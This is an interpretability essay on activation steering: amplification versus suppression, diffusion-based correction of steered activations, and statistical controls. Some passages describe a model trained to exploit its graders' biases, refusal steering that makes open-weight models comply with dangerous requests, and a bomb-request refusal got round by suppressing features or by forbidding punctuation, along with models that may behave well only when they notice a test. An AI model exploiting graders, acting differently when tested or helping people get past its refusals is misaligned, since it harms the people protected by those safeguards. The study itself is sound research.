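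The other explanation is that the excess drives the later layers through a route they don't normally use. In principle, we could distinguish the two explanations by adding the missing features at their natural values, which should work without any multiplication if the mechanism is incomplete. Until someone finds those features, the need to multiply by four to six leaves doubt about how the model normally handles the task. The change did come at the same strength in three languages, which suggests a shared mechanism of some kind.

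Self-repair could also raise the steering strength required, because later layers partly cancel the intervention, just as they partly compensate for an ablation. A feature might then have to be steered to a stronger than normal activation to have an effect in an experiment, even though it has that effect at ordinary strength in normal use, when other components don't counteract it.

### If suppression agrees with amplification

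Another reply is to remove the feature on inputs where the model normally does B. If amplifying the feature produces B and removing it makes B less common, it is harder to argue that the feature has nothing to do with B in normal use. For a sparse feature, removal also has the advantage of setting the activation to 0, its usual value, rather than to an unusual value such as 50.

Lindsey and colleagues found agreement of this kind when the model wrote rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, features for possible last words of the second line were already active, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the end of the second line. Adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems made the second line end in the corresponding word 70% of the time.

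"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tested where in a poem steering works. The experiment suppressed "rabbit" and the alternative rhyme "habit" while adding "green", intervening at a single token each time. This worked only at the line break, where the planning features are normally active. If the vector had simply pushed the model toward the idea of green, we would expect it to work at other tokens too.

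Results from the two directions don't always match. Features for unfamiliar names seemed to help the model decline to answer questions about people it doesn't know. But when Lindsey and colleagues activated these features on a question about Michael Jordan, the model didn't decline.

Such a mismatch has several possible readings:

| Amplifying the feature produces B | Suppressing it reduces B | Likely readings |
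|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the feature contributes to B, unless both pushes were strong enough to do damage |
| yes | no | the network has other ways to produce B, or the push worked through an abnormal route |
| no | yes | B needs the feature together with something else |
| no | no | the feature doesn't matter for B, or other features compensate |

Suppressing a feature is the natural counterpart of amplifying it only if the suppression stops at zero. Lindsey and colleagues often go below zero. In their first example, on how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they inhibit features by clamping them to a negative multiple of their original value. This is also a strong push, in the opposite direction, so a sceptic can raise the same objection to it as to amplification.

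Their method also guarantees that the direct effects on features before a chosen layer match the prediction, because it fixes the model's activations up to that layer at the perturbed values. Only what happens after that layer can test the prediction, and they consider the effect on the model's output the most important check.

Agreement between steering vectors is less informative if they work through the same circuits. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) compared vectors that different methods had produced for making a model refuse requests, and found that they worked through largely interchangeable circuits. Freezing all the attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.75%, so steering acts mainly through what the attention heads copy and hardly at all through which tokens they attend to. These findings help explain how refusal steering works, but successes with several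 such vectors aren't independent evidence, and their agreement doesn't show that ordinary refusals use the same circuits.

### If the claim is only about what the model can do

The sceptic accepts that the weights can produce B, and sometimes that is all a researcher wants to show. If a model's weights are public and a simple vector makes it stop refusing dangerous requests, anyone can use the vector, whether or not the resulting state is natural. Someone who steers a model to control it needs to know whether the effect is reliable across prompts, which is hard enough to establish, but doesn't need to know how the model would have behaved without steering.

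Steering a model into a behaviour may not show that the model had the ability, because the vector may supply the behaviour itself. Every token has a direction in the last layer that raises its logit. Adding enough of the one for "Paris" makes any model say "Paris" after any prompt, even one that never learned where the Eiffel Tower is. But a single vector can't contain a correct answer to each of a thousand different questions, so the more the output varies correctly with the prompt, the more of it must have come from the model.

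This distinction matters for experiments on introspection, in which researchers add a concept's vector and ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought. If the model says it notices the ocean after researchers add the vector for "ocean", the vector may just have made the word more likely, in which case the reply isn't evidence of introspection. A report of something unusual before the word "ocean" has appeared is better evidence, provided that the model doesn't give such reports when no vector is added. Even then, the experiment would show that the weights can connect an internal state to a report about it, but not how often the model's ordinary remarks about itself use such a connection, because ordinary conversations don't involve added vectors.

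Developers may suspect that a model behaves well in safety tests because it has recognised them as tests. To check, they can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether misbehaviour increases. Suppose it rises from 1% to 9%. If steering with random vectors of the same length raises it to 8%, the result mostly reflects damage, since a disrupted model may follow its rules less well. If random vectors leave the rate at 1% or 2%, the representation was probably reducing misbehaviour. Even then, 9% isn't a forecast for real use, because the suppression may also have removed something else, such as a general wariness, and real users' requests differ from the test prompts in many other ways.

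### Keeping steered activations near natural ones

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the abnormal part of a steered activation and keep the intended part. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In training, they mix a real activation z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

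and the network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. By following this prediction backwards in small steps, it can turn pure noise into something that looks like a real activation.

The correction mixes a steered activation half and half with noise (t = 0.5), and a denoising network then removes the noise in 20 steps. This is meant to erase the fine details that make the state abnormal while keeping the large shift towards the concept. A higher starting t gives a stronger correction but loses more of the original activation.

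For example, suppose that one coordinate, after rescaling, is always 1 or −1 on normal text, equally often, and that steering moves it from −1 to 6. Mixing gives 3 plus half of a random draw from the standard normal distribution. A perfect denoiser moves this to 1, because it only produces values that occur on normal text. The corrected state keeps the sign that steering gave it but loses the excess. In effect, the experimenter gets the result of steering at a natural strength without having to find that strength by hand.

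By the same arithmetic, the correction can also corrupt a coordinate that nobody has steered. A coordinate at −1 becomes −0.5 plus half of a random draw, and in the 16% of cases where the draw exceeds 1, the denoiser returns 1 instead of −1. In a real network, other coordinates carry related information, which helps to prevent some of these mistakes but not all.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of the correction itself by applying it to activations they hadn't steered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They acknowledge that their method loses information and suggest also giving the denoiser the original activation.

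The correction improved steering toward 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features, persona traits such as "evil", and positive sentiment. Another language model scored how strongly each output expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, the corrected outputs expressed the concept more strongly. In the sentiment task, which included correction models of different sizes, those trained with more computation did better. The correction helped most in that task at r of 1 or more, where the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation.

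This suggests that some failures of steering with autoencoder features come from abnormal states. For example, steering towards a feature for scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method" over and over. With the corrected version of steering, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about testing methods.

These results are about control. Using the correction as a test of mechanism is riskier, because a behaviour can disappear after the correction for three different reasons:

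- The behaviour depended on the abnormal part of the state. This is what the sceptic suspects.
- The correction returned the feature to its old value, so the experiment no longer tests the feature. The experimenter can find out by measuring the feature after the correction.
- The correction damaged other information that the behaviour needs. Correcting an unsteered activation, on inputs where the model already shows the behaviour, will reveal this.

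Moving a steered state back to the nearest normal average can remove the effect even when the network used one of its ordinary units, as happened in Grant and colleagues' small ReLU network.

A behaviour that survives the correction is better supported, but the corrected states may not be fully natural either. Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare generated activations with real ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for generated activations, 6.91 for autoencoder reconstructions and 2.60 for a second set of real activations. In the smaller model, the best version reached 0.53, against 0.22 for a second real set. In both models, the generated activations were more than twice as far from the real ones as a second real sample was. The Fréchet distance, like the Mahalanobis distance, uses only means and covariances, so it can miss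 generated activations that fall in a gap between real ones.

The method also handles each token separately and at one layer. Each activation can therefore look normal by itself even when the model never produces that sequence of activations, or doesn't produce it for that prompt.

### Controls for a steering claim

**Random directions of equal size.** The experimenter repeats the intervention with n random vectors of the same length and counts the number k that have at least as large an effect. The chance of a result this extreme, if v were no different from a random direction, is

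p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If none of 19 random vectors is as effective as the steering vector v, p is 0.05. Getting p down to 0.01 takes 99 random vectors. Some experiments use only one or two, which can't establish much.

Random vectors are also a weak control, because so little of a random vector lies along any particular feature's direction. They test for general damage. To test whether the concept matters, the experimenter should also steer with other real features, matched for length and for how far they exceed their natural range. The general "bomb" features in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment served this purpose.

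A steering curve should include several strengths between zero and the largest value that the feature takes on normal text. It should also show the model's general ability at each strength, because a behaviour that appears only as general ability falls may be a result of that decline. The largest value should be measured on text similar to that used in the experiment, and the number of tokens should be stated.

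The reverse intervention sets the feature to zero on inputs where it is naturally active and the model naturally does B. If the effect requires setting the feature to a negative value, the paper should report this as a second strong intervention.

**Natural inputs that raise the feature.** The experimenter finds or writes text on which the feature is naturally high and checks whether B becomes more common. The sceptic's objection is weakest here because the experimenter has not modified the activations. But such text also differs in other ways, so this control works best together with the reverse intervention on the same inputs.

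Lindsey and colleagues both observed and inhibited features in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in its training. One feature represented those biases. Without being amplified, it was active on all 100 short prompts written as a chat with an assistant, but on only one of the 100 when the same text appeared without the chat format. The model had learned that the graders liked poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited this feature and related ones on a poetry prompt, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

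A prompt can also test the same hypothesis as suppressing features. In the spelled-out bomb request, the model refused only when it reached a new sentence, and features that mark new sentences seemed to make the refusal possible. When these features were set to zero and the attention patterns were allowed to change in response, the model kept complying. Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model not to use punctuation, so that no new sentence would begin, without changing any activations. It wrote for longer without refusing, as expected from the steering experiment.
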